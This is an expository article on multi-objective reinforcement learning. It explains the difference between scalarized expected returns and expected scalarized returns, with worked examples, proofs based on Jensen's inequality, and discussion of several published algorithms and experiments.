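# Expected scalarized returns and scalarized expected returns in multi-objective reinforcement learning

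## Vector rewards, utility functions and the two orders of averaging

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns from several rewards at once, such as the electricity that a dam produces and the water that it leaves for farmers downstream. To compare courses of action, the agent's designer needs a utility function, which turns the list of rewards into a single number. Because results vary from one run to the next, the designer also has to take an average, either before or after applying the utility function. *Scalarized expected returns* (SER) means applying the utility function to the average result, while *expected scalarized returns* (ESR) means applying it to each result and then averaging. The order makes no difference if the utility function is a weighted sum, but with other functions the two orders can favour different behaviour. When the rewards stand for the welfare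 of different people, the choice between SER and ESR becomes an old dispute in social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's interests into one ranking) about whether fairness concerns people's chances or what they end up with.

### Rewards that come as a list

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and observing what follows. At each step it is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) includes the example of a reservoir. The state would include the water level, the action would be how much water to release through the gates, and rainfall would make the next state partly random.

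A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, or the probabilities of its actions if the rule involves dice. One execution of a policy from start to end is a *run* (most papers say "episode"). The *return* of a run is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

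The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and is often 1 in problems with a fixed number of steps. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return $E[G]$, the probability-weighted average of $G$ over all possible runs.

The multi-objective version differs only in that each reward is a vector, with one component per objective. For the reservoir, the components might be the amounts of electricity, irrigation and flood damage, with damage counted as a negative number. The return $G$ is then also a vector, and so is its average. This model is called a multi-objective Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

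That change removes the obvious way to rank policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) gives the example of the results (1, 0) and (0, 1), neither of which is better than the other. One policy clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance, and it cannot rank many pairs of policies.

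Engineers often avoid the problem by writing a single reward that combines a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for each unit of power and a deduction for every dry field. They train the agent, look at what it does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer sees only the trade-offs that happen to come up, and has to make a decision that belongs to someone else (for a reservoir, perhaps a government). They also object that some preferences cannot be expressed mathematically as a sum of step-by-step rewards. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) raise the same mathematical objection in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, in reply to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the claim that maximizing one cumulative reward can stand in for any goal.

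So somebody has to supply a *utility function* $u$ (many papers say "scalarization function"), which takes a vector of returns and gives back one number. Researchers usually assume that it is increasing, so that more of one objective with no loss in the others never hurts. Beyond that it can have almost any shape. The simplest is linear:

$$u(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_m x_m$$

with a fixed price $w_i$ for each unit of objective $i$. This is the right form for a mine that sells several minerals at known prices. But Roijers and colleagues also imagine a mine owner with three sites to choose from, one with only the first mineral, one with only the second, and one with both. The owner prefers the third site because it at least partly satisfies two kinds of client. If that site is poor enough, no set of prices makes it the best of the three, so the owner has a non-linear utility function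 whether or not anyone has ever written it down.

### Three actions and a coin

A small problem in Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, has the same shape and comes with numbers. After an opening step that pays nothing, the agent takes one of three actions and the run ends. Nothing in the environment is random. The returns are:

- $a_1$: (9, 1)
- $a_2$: (4, 4)
- $a_3$: (1, 9)

Under a linear utility function with weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, $a_1$ is worth $1+8w$, $a_3$ is worth $9-8w$, and $a_2$ is worth 4 whatever the weights. The better of $a_1$ and $a_3$ is always worth at least 5, so the balanced action $a_2$ is never optimal under a linear utility function.

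Kim and colleagues then switch to *Nash welfare* in its logarithmic form, $u(x) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$, the logarithm of the product of the two components. It comes from economics, where each component is a different person's welfare and a utility function of such components is called a *welfare function*. Nash welfare favours balance because adding one unit to the smaller component raises utility more than adding it to the larger one, and utility is minus infinity if either component is zero. The products here are 9 for $a_1$, 16 for $a_2$ and 9 for $a_3$, so $a_2$ is the best single action.

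Now let the agent toss a fair coin between $a_1$ and $a_3$. On average it collects (5, 5), with a product of 25. In every actual run, though, it collects (9, 1) or (1, 9), with a product of 9. Whether the coin beats the balanced action depends on which of those two numbers counts, and SER and ESR are the two ways of settling that:

$$\text{SER}(\pi) = u\big(E[G]\big), \qquad \text{ESR}(\pi) = E\big[u(G)\big]$$

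Both expectations run over everything that can vary while the agent follows policy $\pi$. The scores come out as follows, with natural logarithms.

| Policy | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_1$ | (9, 1) | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Always $a_2$ | (4, 4) | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| $a_1$ or $a_3$, half and half | (5, 5) | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |

Under SER the coin toss is in fact the best policy of all. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities of the three actions, the problem is to maximize

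$$\log(9p_1 + 4p_2 + p_3) + \log(p_1 + 4p_2 + 9p_3)$$

This expression is concave and symmetric in $p_1$ and $p_3$, so some best solution has $p_1 = p_3$. Both averages then equal $5 - p_2$, so the agent does best by never choosing $a_2$. A biased coin can also beat the balanced action. If the agent chooses $a_1$ with any probability strictly between 1/8 and 7/8, and $a_3$ otherwise, the product of averages is above 16.

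Under ESR the calculation is much easier because the score, $p_1 \log 9 + p_2 \log 16 + p_3 \log 9$, is a weighted average of three fixed numbers. The largest is $\log 16$, so the agent should choose $a_2$ every time. This result is slightly uncomfortable, since the coin toss between $a_1$ and $a_3$ delivers more of *both* objectives on average. If the objectives were two people, both would have better prospects under the coin toss, although one of them would always finish with 1. But no run ever delivers the average of (5, 5), and ESR applies the utility function to the return of each run before averaging.

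### Where the distinction came from

The distinction goes back to the survey by Roijers and colleagues, whose journal version dates from 2013. Up to its closing pages the survey applies the utility function after the expectation. In a section on future work the authors name this formulation the "scalarization of the expected return", remark that it is standard in the literature, and put the reverse order beside it. They knew of no work on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used the reverse order, although it seemed to them the better fit for many real problems. (Roughly, they thought SER suited a policy that runs many times for the same user, and ESR one that runs only once or for a different user each time.)

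Their own example uses the product of the two objectives as the utility function. The first action leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) at every later step or to one that gives (0, 3). The second action always leads to a state that gives (1, 1). Let $k = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ be the total discount weight of those later steps. The first action has an average return of $(1.5k, 1.5k)$, so its SER score is $2.25k^2$, compared with $k^2$ for the second. The first action's ESR score is 0, because in every run one objective has a return of 0.

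In 2021, Hayes and colleagues still described SER as the usual criterion in reinforcement learning and ESR as badly understudied, though they noted that game theorists mostly use ESR. Felten and colleagues likewise found that most published algorithms target SER or assume a linear utility function.

### Why linear functions make the question disappear

The popularity of linear functions probably explains some of this neglect, because with a linear $u$ there is nothing to choose between. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and constants pass straight through:

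$$E[u(G)] = E\Big[\sum_i w_i G_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i E[G_i] = u(E[G])$$

With weights 0.7 and 0.3, a run with $a_1$ is worth 6.6 and a run with $a_3$ is worth 3.4, so the coin toss between them is worth 5 on average. The average return, (5, 5), is also worth 5.

The same algebra works within a run. A weighted sum of the total rewards equals the total of the weighted rewards, so the designer can apply the weights at each step and give the agent a single reward. As Roijers and colleagues point out, this makes the problem a standard single-objective one that standard methods can solve.

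In general, only linear functions have this property, with or without an added constant, which doesn't affect how they rank outcomes or policies. If the utility of the average equals the average of the utilities for every gamble between two outcomes, then the graph of $u$ is straight between any two points, so $u$ is linear up to a constant. For any other $u$, the two scores differ on some gamble. Whether this difference changes the choice of policy depends on the outcomes that the policies in the problem can produce.

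### Jensen's inequality

By Jensen's inequality, ESR is never higher than SER when the utility function is concave. A function is *concave* if its graph lies on or above every straight line between two of its points, or in economic terms, if it has diminishing returns. Logarithmic Nash welfare is an example.

The proof is short. Let $m = E[G]$ be the average return. Because $u$ is concave, there is a flat surface that touches its graph at $m$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. In symbols, there is a vector $g$ (the gradient, if $u$ is smooth) such that for every possible return $x$

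$$u(x) \le u(m) + g \cdot (x - m)$$

Put the random return $G$ in place of $x$ and take expectations on both sides. The average of $G - m$ is zero, so the last term drops out, and what remains is

$$E[u(G)] \le u(E[G])$$

If $u$ is convex, with increasing returns, the inequality reverses. Kim and colleagues observe that work on SER typically uses concave functions because they promote balance between the objectives, while work on ESR is not restricted to concave functions.

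The inequality compares two scores of the same policy, so it doesn't by itself determine which policy ranks higher. The ranking depends on the size of the gap between those scores. With a concave function, spreading a policy's returns further apart around the same average can only lower its ESR score or leave it unchanged, and it doesn't affect the SER score. In the three-action problem, the order reverses because the coin toss drops from log 25 to log 9 between the two columns of the table, while the balanced action has no spread and keeps the same score.

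There is a trap here for anyone who works with Nash welfare. People write it as a product, as a geometric mean or as a sum of logarithms, and under SER these are interchangeable, since all three rank average returns in the same order. Under ESR they are not. Consider a fair gamble between (1, 1) and (7, 7), and compare it with a sure (4, 4). The averages are identical, so SER calls it a tie in every version. Under ESR:

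- with the product, the gamble scores 25 against 16 and wins;
- with the geometric mean, both score 4;
- with logarithms, the gamble scores log 7 against log 16 and loses.

The first of these also shows why concavity matters. For a concave function, Jensen's inequality means the ESR score can't exceed the SER score, but the product of two quantities isn't concave, and the gamble's ESR score of 25 is above its SER score of 16. An instruction to "maximize expected Nash welfare" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which version.

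### Chance that the agent brings itself

The order of averaging can matter even when the environment is deterministic. In the three-action problem, the only randomness comes from the agent's coin toss.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a classical theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy is optimal, so the agent never needs to randomize. Similarly, under ESR, picking one of several policies at random before the run and sticking to it can't beat the best of them, because the resulting score is the weighted average of their ESR scores. Under SER, the return vectors are averaged before $u$ is applied, so with a concave $u$ the mixture can score higher than every policy in it. For example, if $u(v) = \log v_1 + \log v_2$, mixing policies with expected returns (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally gives (5, 5), which raises the SER score from log 9 to log 25. An agent that maximizes SER can therefore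 have a reason to randomize even when everything else is deterministic.

If the designer rules out randomized policies, as Roijers and colleagues suggest may be right when the policy decides a patient's treatment, each policy in a deterministic environment has exactly one possible return. That return is also its average, so SER and ESR coincide for every utility function, linear or not. In the three-action problem, both would then recommend $a_2$; they disagree there only because policies are allowed to randomize. In the earlier example with the (3, 0) and (0, 3) states, ruling out randomized policies would change nothing, because the environment itself is random.

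The agent can also alternate between actions without flipping a coin. Felten and colleagues mention the option of using one policy for one run and another for the next. An agent that takes $a_1$ on odd days and $a_3$ on even days averages (5, 5) per day over any even number of days, although each single day is as lopsided as before.

If the run is long enough, the agent can do its alternating inside it. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from D. J. White (1982) with a single state and three actions that pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), where the agent chooses again at every step, forever. Switching back and forth between the first two actions gives a return of

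$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$$

and this beats always taking (1, 1), on both objectives, whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. There is no randomness in it, so SER and ESR give it the same score, and under any strictly increasing utility function both prefer it to the constant (1, 1). So the same lopsided payments can set the two criteria against each other or leave them in agreement, depending on whether the balancing happens within one run or across several.

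A third option applies the utility function to the reward vector of each step, then adds up the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls this "returns of scalarised rewards". It makes sense when the combination of rewards at one moment matters in itself, for example when the designer wants to penalize a dangerous combination whenever it occurs, even if the totals are good.

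## One run or many: when each criterion fits the problem

Most advice on choosing between SER and ESR repeats the rule of thumb from the survey by Roijers and colleagues. SER fits when one user runs the policy many times and benefits according to the average outcome, and ESR fits when only the outcome of a single run matters, as when a doctor treats a patient once. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) accordingly classifies the search for a neural network design, which engineers run once, under ESR, and a traffic-light controller that runs all day under SER.

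For the medical case, Roijers and colleagues imagine a policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient little relief with mild side effects. The average over patients might look excellent, but no patient receives it, and each would probably dislike the treatment they got.

The number of runs alone doesn't determine which criterion fits. Hayes and colleagues describe a daily commuter for whom SER is appropriate if the employer is flexible, because early arrivals make up for late ones, but ESR is appropriate if the employer fines every late arrival. The commuter makes the same number of trips in both cases, and the only difference is whether a good day can offset a bad one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a factory that makes several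 products. Its manager can aim for good average output of each product only if there is a warehouse to store one day's surplus for later orders.

### From one run to many

The link between the two criteria is easy to derive. Suppose that a user runs the same policy $N$ times, that the runs are independent, and that what matters to the user is the average return over all of them:

$$\bar G_N = \frac{1}{N}\,(G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_N)$$

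The policy's expected utility over the whole period is then $E[u(\bar G_N)]$. With $N = 1$, this is ESR by definition. As $N$ grows, $\bar G_N$ converges to $E[G]$ by the law of large numbers. If $u$ is continuous, $u(\bar G_N)$ also converges to $u(E[G])$. If $u$ is bounded as well, the unlikely values of $\bar G_N$ far from $E[G]$ contribute little to the expectation, so $E[u(\bar G_N)]$ converges to $u(E[G])$, which is SER.

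Take a fair coin that pays (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails, and let $u$ be the product of the two components. If $K$ of the $N$ tosses come up heads, the average return is $(K/N,\ 1-K/N)$. The mean of $K/N$ is $1/2$ and its variance is $1/(4N)$, so the mean of its square is $1/4 + 1/(4N)$, and

$$E[u(\bar G_N)] = \frac12 - \left(\frac14 + \frac{1}{4N}\right) = \frac14\left(1 - \frac1N\right)$$

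The value is 0 for one run, 0.125 for two and 0.225 for ten, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of runs grows. If a commuter makes 200 trips a year and their employer looks only at the yearly record, the commuter would lose almost nothing by using the SER figure.

A few runs can be enough to change which criterion fits. In the three-action problem, with logarithmic Nash welfare, the balanced action is worth log 16 ≈ 2.77 however often the agent repeats it. Tossing a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is worth 2.20 over one run, 2.71 over two and 2.91 over three. The coin toss is therefore the better choice for a user whose results add up over three runs.

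This calculation assumes that the agent tosses a fresh coin each time. An agent that alternated between the two actions would in effect treat two runs as one long run and apply ESR to that. Choosing between SER and ESR therefore means assuming a period over which results add up, and people can describe the same activity either way. Felten and colleagues give investments as an example of a repetitive application that suits SER. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) uses a trading strategy to illustrate the opposite case, because an investor can deploy it only once in the real world. Both descriptions are reasonable, since an investor may make thousands of trades while saving for a single retirement.

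### How fast the gap closes, and when it doesn't

For a smooth utility function, the gap between $E[u(\bar G_N)]$ and SER shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. Write $m$ for the average return $E[G]$. With the product of two objectives the relation is exact:

$$E[u(\bar G_N)] = m_1 m_2 + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G_1, G_2)}{N}$$

where the subscripts now stand for objectives and the covariance measures how far the two returns rise and fall together within a run. For the coin it is $-1/4$, since one objective always gains at the other's expense.

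Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general version. They apply the objective to the frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action there, and they minimize costs instead of maximizing utility. Translated into utilities, their theorem concerns functions that are *strongly concave*, meaning that the graph bends downward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. The $N$-run score then falls short of the SER score by at least

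$$\frac{c}{2N} \times (\text{sum of the variances within a single run})$$

The coin meets this bound exactly, with $c = 1$ along the line of possible averages and variances that sum to $1/2$.

Mutti and colleagues had suggested that the difference between the two criteria might fade if each run were infinitely long. Santos and colleagues refute this with an example in which an agent's first move takes it to one of two states, where it stays forever. If it picks at random, it spends the rest of each run in a single state, however long the run lasts. Longer runs help only if the agent gets further chances to correct the imbalance.

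Mutti and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a designer can lose by optimizing for infinitely many runs when only $n$ will happen. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the length of the run and the number of states. It covers the worst case, so the actual loss in a given problem may be small or zero. The loss is most worrying at $n = 1$, and their example is a robot that engineers train in a simulator and then judge on a single real run.

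The conditions on $u$ matter in practice because a utility function that requires meeting a target is not continuous. Suppose that a user of the (1, 0)-or-(0, 1) coin is satisfied only if both averages reach 0.5, so that $u$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The SER score is 1. But the user is never satisfied after an odd number of tosses, and after an even number is satisfied only if heads and tails tie exactly. The chance of a tie is 1/2 for two tosses, about 25% for ten and about 8% for a hundred, so more runs make the SER score less accurate. Vamplew and colleagues use a utility function of this kind, where the goal is to maximize one objective subject to a threshold on the other.

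Boundedness fails for logarithmic Nash welfare when someone or something can end up with zero. In $N$ tosses of the same coin there is always some chance, $2^{1-N}$, that every toss lands on the same side. One average is then zero, so the expected utility is minus infinity for every finite $N$, although the SER score is a respectable log 0.25 ≈ −1.39. A designer might regard this as a flaw in the logarithm. It could also be a fair description of a user for whom one total failure is ruinous. (The derivation also assumes that all $N$ runs take place, which bankruptcy after the second would prevent.)

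### Three workers and three toxic tasks

A single problem can involve several periods. Mertens and colleagues give an example from toxicology in *It's a matter of timescale*. Toxicologists distinguish acute exposure (up to 24 hours), sub-acute exposure (up to 28 days), sub-chronic exposure (less than 90 days) and chronic exposure. A large dose in one day can harm a worker who would have tolerated the same amount spread over a month, and a harmless daily dose can become dangerous if it continues.

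In their experiment an employer assigns three employees to three toxic tasks every day for 30 days, which make up one run. An employee's daily dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the employee's skill, plus some random noise. Without the noise, the doses are:

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
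| Employee 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The three doses are the three objectives. For each employee, utility follows an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the dose rises. It passes through one half at a dose of 25 for a single day and at 400 for a month. The total is the sum over the three employees. Mertens and colleagues trained four policies:

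- The first maximized the daily utility, summed over the run (the per-step criterion). It kept employees on the tasks that matched their skill and avoided switching.
- The second maximized the expected utility of the monthly doses (ESR). It rotated the employees so that everyone's monthly dose stayed around 400, at the price of sometimes exceeding the daily limit.
- The third maximized the utility of the long-run average monthly doses (SER). It rotated employees 1 and 2 to keep them under the limit and sacrificed employee 3, the least skilled.
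- The fourth maximized the product of all three utilities, with the daily one averaged over the month. It put employee 3 on the most toxic task even more often than the SER policy did.

The first policy shows most clearly why the period matters. When skill matches task, the mean daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25. But employee 1 receives about 525 over the month, well above 400, and applying a criterion to each day separately would not reveal this.

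Mertens and colleagues take the sacrifice as a sign that the problem is too hard and that the employer needs more staff or better protection. Their own figures support this view, since even a schedule that equalizes the doses leaves each employee with about 406 a month, noise aside.

The contrast between the ESR and SER policies is much weaker evidence. Suppose that employee 3 does task 1 every day while employee 1 does task 2 and employee 2 does task 3. Without noise, their monthly doses are 1,680, 187.5 and 120, with utilities of about 0.00, 0.99 and 1.00, or 1.98 in total. A schedule that holds everyone near 400 gives each employee a utility of about 0.5, or 1.5 in total. Monthly doses under a fixed schedule vary too little between runs to reverse that order, so if the code follows the published formulas, sacrificing employee 3 scores higher under ESR as well. The ESR training algorithm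 probably just happened to find the balanced policy, even though a better one existed. Sacrificing one employee scores well because the utility curve is nearly flat at high doses, so further harm to a worker who is already badly exposed barely lowers total utility.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the combined result. Leaving everyone on the task that matches their skill gives a product of about 10.9, compared with 7.9 for the constant sacrifice. The product is also taken over timescales, not people, so a policy can do tolerably on all three factors while one employee does terribly on each.

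Mertens and colleagues call the experiment an illustrative proof of concept. They used three random seeds and a different algorithm for each criterion, so differences between the policies may reflect the algorithms. The argument that one decision can have effects over several periods still holds. A company may care about average waiting time because it affects costs, and about the longest individual waits because they lead to bad reviews. Radiotherapy has to limit the damage in each session while delivering a total dose large enough to kill the tumour. Mertens and colleagues also point out that sub-chronic exposure would cover about three of their monthly runs, which puts it between ESR and SER, at $N = 3$ in the notation above.

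### The same choice in robust optimization

Engineers who optimize designs under uncertainty face the same choice, even without a learning agent. They often replace the expectation with another *risk measure*, a rule that summarizes a range of possible outcomes, such as the worst case or a low percentile. In *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024) distinguish two procedures. The first, "robustify then scalarise", applies the risk measure to the objectives and then applies the utility function to the results. The second reverses the order. When the risk measure is the expectation, the first procedure is SER and the second is ESR.

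They likewise advise robustifying first for a design that someone will use many times and judge on its overall record, and scalarizing first for a design that has to do well on each occasion. If the aim is to hit a target vector, robustifying first minimizes the distance between the target and the average outcome, while scalarizing first minimizes the average distance between the target and the actual outcomes. For example, a rifle whose shots scatter widely but evenly around the bullseye is perfect by the first standard, because its average shot is on target, but poor by the second.

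Replacing the expectation with a risk measure can reverse the comparison, however. One example is a fair gamble between (9, 1) and (1, 9), with the product as the utility function and the worst case as the risk measure. Taking the worst case of each objective first gives (1, 1), which scores 1. Scalarizing first gives 9, because the product is 9 in both outcomes. The gamble therefore loses to a sure (2, 2), which scores 4, under the first procedure but beats it under the second. Scoring the objectives separately now makes the gamble look worse than either of its outcomes, whereas with expectations it made the gamble look better.

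The large-numbers argument doesn't apply here either, because no series of runs averages (1, 1). Robustifying first would still make sense for someone who cares about the worst value of each objective over a long period, even if those values occur on different days.

For some combinations, the order of robustifying and scalarizing doesn't matter. Tu and colleagues show this for the worst case combined with a utility function that takes the smallest of the (suitably weighted) objectives, since the minimums over outcomes and objectives can be taken in either order. They also see a practical advantage in robustifying first, because an engineer can then present the result to stakeholders as an ordinary trade-off between risk-adjusted objectives, whereas scalarizing first requires someone to state their preferences at the outset.

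### Limiting the variation between runs

Vamplew and colleagues propose the intermediate aim of maximizing SER subject to a limit on how much returns vary between runs. They imagine a fishing company that has to balance time at sea against the size of the catch. SER seems to suit the company because its cash flow depends on the average trip, but the policy with the best average may produce some catches too large to store and others too small to satisfy its customers.

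In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it reaches. Alternating between the nearest treasure, with a return of (−1, 1) for time and treasure, and the farthest, with (−19, 124), gives an average of (−10, 62.5). That average beats many of the fixed routes on both objectives. Alternating between (−5, 3) and (−14, 50) gives an average of (−9.5, 26.5), but the difference in treasure between trips falls from 123 to 47. A user who dislikes surprises might accept the lower average treasure.

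A strict version of the proposal allows only deterministic policies and picks the one with the highest SER score. This gives the same answer as ESR in Deep Sea Treasure, where nothing is random, but the answers may differ in a stochastic environment.

Somebody has to choose the limit on variation, and the limit can penalize variation that does no harm. In the product formula above, variation matters through the covariance between the objectives, so a policy whose objectives rise and fall together gains from it. If the fishing company knows that its cold store evens out the catch over about five trips, it could maximize $E[u(\bar G_5)]$ directly. The penalty for uneven trips would then follow from the size of the store and the company's utility function.

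## Computing a policy under each criterion

Once a designer has settled on a criterion, an algorithm has to find the policy that scores best on it. With a single reward, most algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a state into the reward now and the value of what comes later. If $V(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$ onwards and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then

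$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

An algorithm can solve this backwards from the end of the run, or it can start with rough estimates and correct them after each step, as Q-learning does. Either way, it chooses an action in $s$ based only on $s$ and what follows. This works because the rewards the agent collected before reaching $s$ add the same amount to every option, and the choice at $s$ has no effect on runs that never get there.

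When the utility function is non-linear, the best action can depend on the rewards already collected in the run (under ESR) or on the returns from other runs (under SER). *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates the ESR problem with the product of two objectives. Suppose the agent can finish its run with a further (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has collected nothing so far, (1, 1) is better, because the products are 1 and 0. But if it has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the products are 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is better.

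Under SER, the best action in one state can depend on the returns in another state that the agent will not visit in that run. Suppose that half of all runs lead at random to a state X, where the return is always (9, 1), and the other half to a state Y, where the agent chooses between (4, 4) and (1, 9). Choosing (1, 9) in Y gives an average of (5, 5) and a product of 25, while choosing (4, 4) gives (6.5, 2.5) and 16.25. If the return in X were (1, 9) instead, (4, 4) would be the better choice in Y, by 16.25 to 9. Under ESR, the agent would choose (4, 4) in both cases.

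### SER: optimizing the whole policy at once

For a smooth utility function $u$, a small change in a policy's average return changes the SER score by roughly a weighted sum of the changes in each objective. The weight on each objective is the slope of $u$ in that direction, evaluated at the average return $m$ of the whole policy. With logarithmic Nash welfare, the weight on objective $i$ is $1/m_i$.

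In the three-action problem, an agent that always takes $a_1$ has an average return of (9, 1), so the weights on the two objectives are 1/9 and 1. With those weights, $a_1$ has a value of 2, $a_2$ about 4.4 and $a_3$ about 9.1. But if the agent switches entirely to $a_3$, the weights swap and $a_1$ has the highest value. An algorithm that always switched entirely to the highest-valued action would therefore alternate between $a_1$ and $a_3$ forever. At the optimum, (5, 5), both weights are 1/5, $a_1$ and $a_3$ each have a value of 2, and $a_2$ has a value of 1.6, so no small change to the policy improves it.

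The usual solution is to stop choosing actions one state at a time and to optimize how often the policy takes each action in each state. Let $d_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The average return is linear in these frequencies, so for a run of $H$ steps without discounting the problem becomes

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\; u\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\, r(s,a)\Big)$$

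subject to

$$\sum_a d_0(s,a) = p_0(s), \qquad \sum_{a'} d_{t+1}(s',a') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $p_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and the second condition holds for every state $s'$ and every step but the last. These *flow constraints* make sure that some policy could actually produce the frequencies, because the probability of being in a state has to equal the probability of arriving there. Kim and colleagues recover that policy by dividing each frequency by the total for its state:

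$$\pi_t(a\mid s) = \frac{d_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d_t(s,a')}$$

In a state that the policy never reaches, the denominator is zero and the policy can choose any action. If $u$ is concave, the optimization problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. If $u$ is linear, the problem is a linear program.

The same formulation shows why an optimal policy may have to randomize. The achievable average returns form a convex shape with flat sides, and each corner is the average return of a deterministic policy. A nonlinear utility function can have its maximum partway along an edge, whereas a linear one always has a maximum at a corner. In the three-action problem, the shape is a triangle with corners (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and (5, 5) is the midpoint of the side between (9, 1) and (1, 9). When $u$ is strictly increasing, the best point lies on the boundary, so with $m$ objectives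 a mixture of at most $m$ deterministic policies is enough.

Solving the program directly requires the transition probabilities, which designers often lack. Estimating the score by applying a concave $u$ to the average of a few samples gives a result that is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. Kim and colleagues, who learn from a fixed dataset, avoid this bias by treating the average return vector as a separate variable and requiring it to match the average under the frequencies. The multipliers that enforce this requirement settle at the slopes of $u$, so they are the prices from above. Knowing them isn't enough, because $a_1$ and $a_3$ tie when the multipliers are equal, and an ordinary learner that broke the tie by always taking $a_1$ would lose the gain from mixing them. Their algorithm penalizes straying from the data, then trains the policy to imitate the actions in the dataset,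 weighting each one to reflect how often the best solution would take it.

### Value-based learners that seek SER

Researchers have also tried to reach the SER optimum with Q-learning, by storing a vector of estimated returns for each action and ranking the vectors with $u$. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this works. In Space Traders, the test problem, an agent flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The objectives are the success rate of the whole trip and the time spent. The user wants to spend as little time as possible while keeping the success rate at 88% or higher.

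Three of the nine deterministic policies meet the threshold. Flying direct and returning indirectly succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, compared with 19.9 for the reverse order and 22 for the indirect route both ways. The learner learned the best of the three policies in only 1 of 20 attempts and the reverse order in 13.

This happens for the same reason as in the X and Y example. At planet B the agent has not yet earned any reward for success, whichever route it took there. The direct route home from B succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the threshold, and is faster than the indirect one. The agent therefore picks it, without counting the runs that failed on the way to B. Two direct legs succeed only 81% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the agent has to take the slow route out to B.

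Noise in the estimates is a further problem, because a small error can lift an option's estimate over the threshold. In one attempt, a few lucky trips made two direct legs look acceptable for a while. To separate the two problems, Ding and colleagues repeated the experiments with a learning rate that fell to zero, so that the estimates settled. They also tried three remedies. The table shows how many attempts out of 20 ended with the best deterministic policy.

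| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 1 | 0 |
| Redesigned reward | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics about other runs | 15 | 20 |
| Choice among whole policies | 14 | 20 |

With less noise, the standard learner settled on the wrong policy every time, so noise wasn't its main problem. The redesigned reward subtracts 1 for a failed trip, so the agent's expected total on arrival at B is lower if it took a risky route. But when Ding and colleagues added a state between the direct route's departure and its possible failure, this information was lost and the learner failed in all 20 attempts.

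Another remedy keeps running averages of the returns in runs that do and don't visit each state. It appeared to work until Ding and colleagues changed the travel times so that flying out indirectly and returning directly became the best policy. The learner then chose the previous best policy in 15 of 20 attempts, and in all 20 with a falling learning rate. Its averages included runs with exploratory actions that the final policy would never take. Only choosing among whole policies addresses the cause, but this doesn't scale. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states, so three actions in each of ten states give 59,049 policies.

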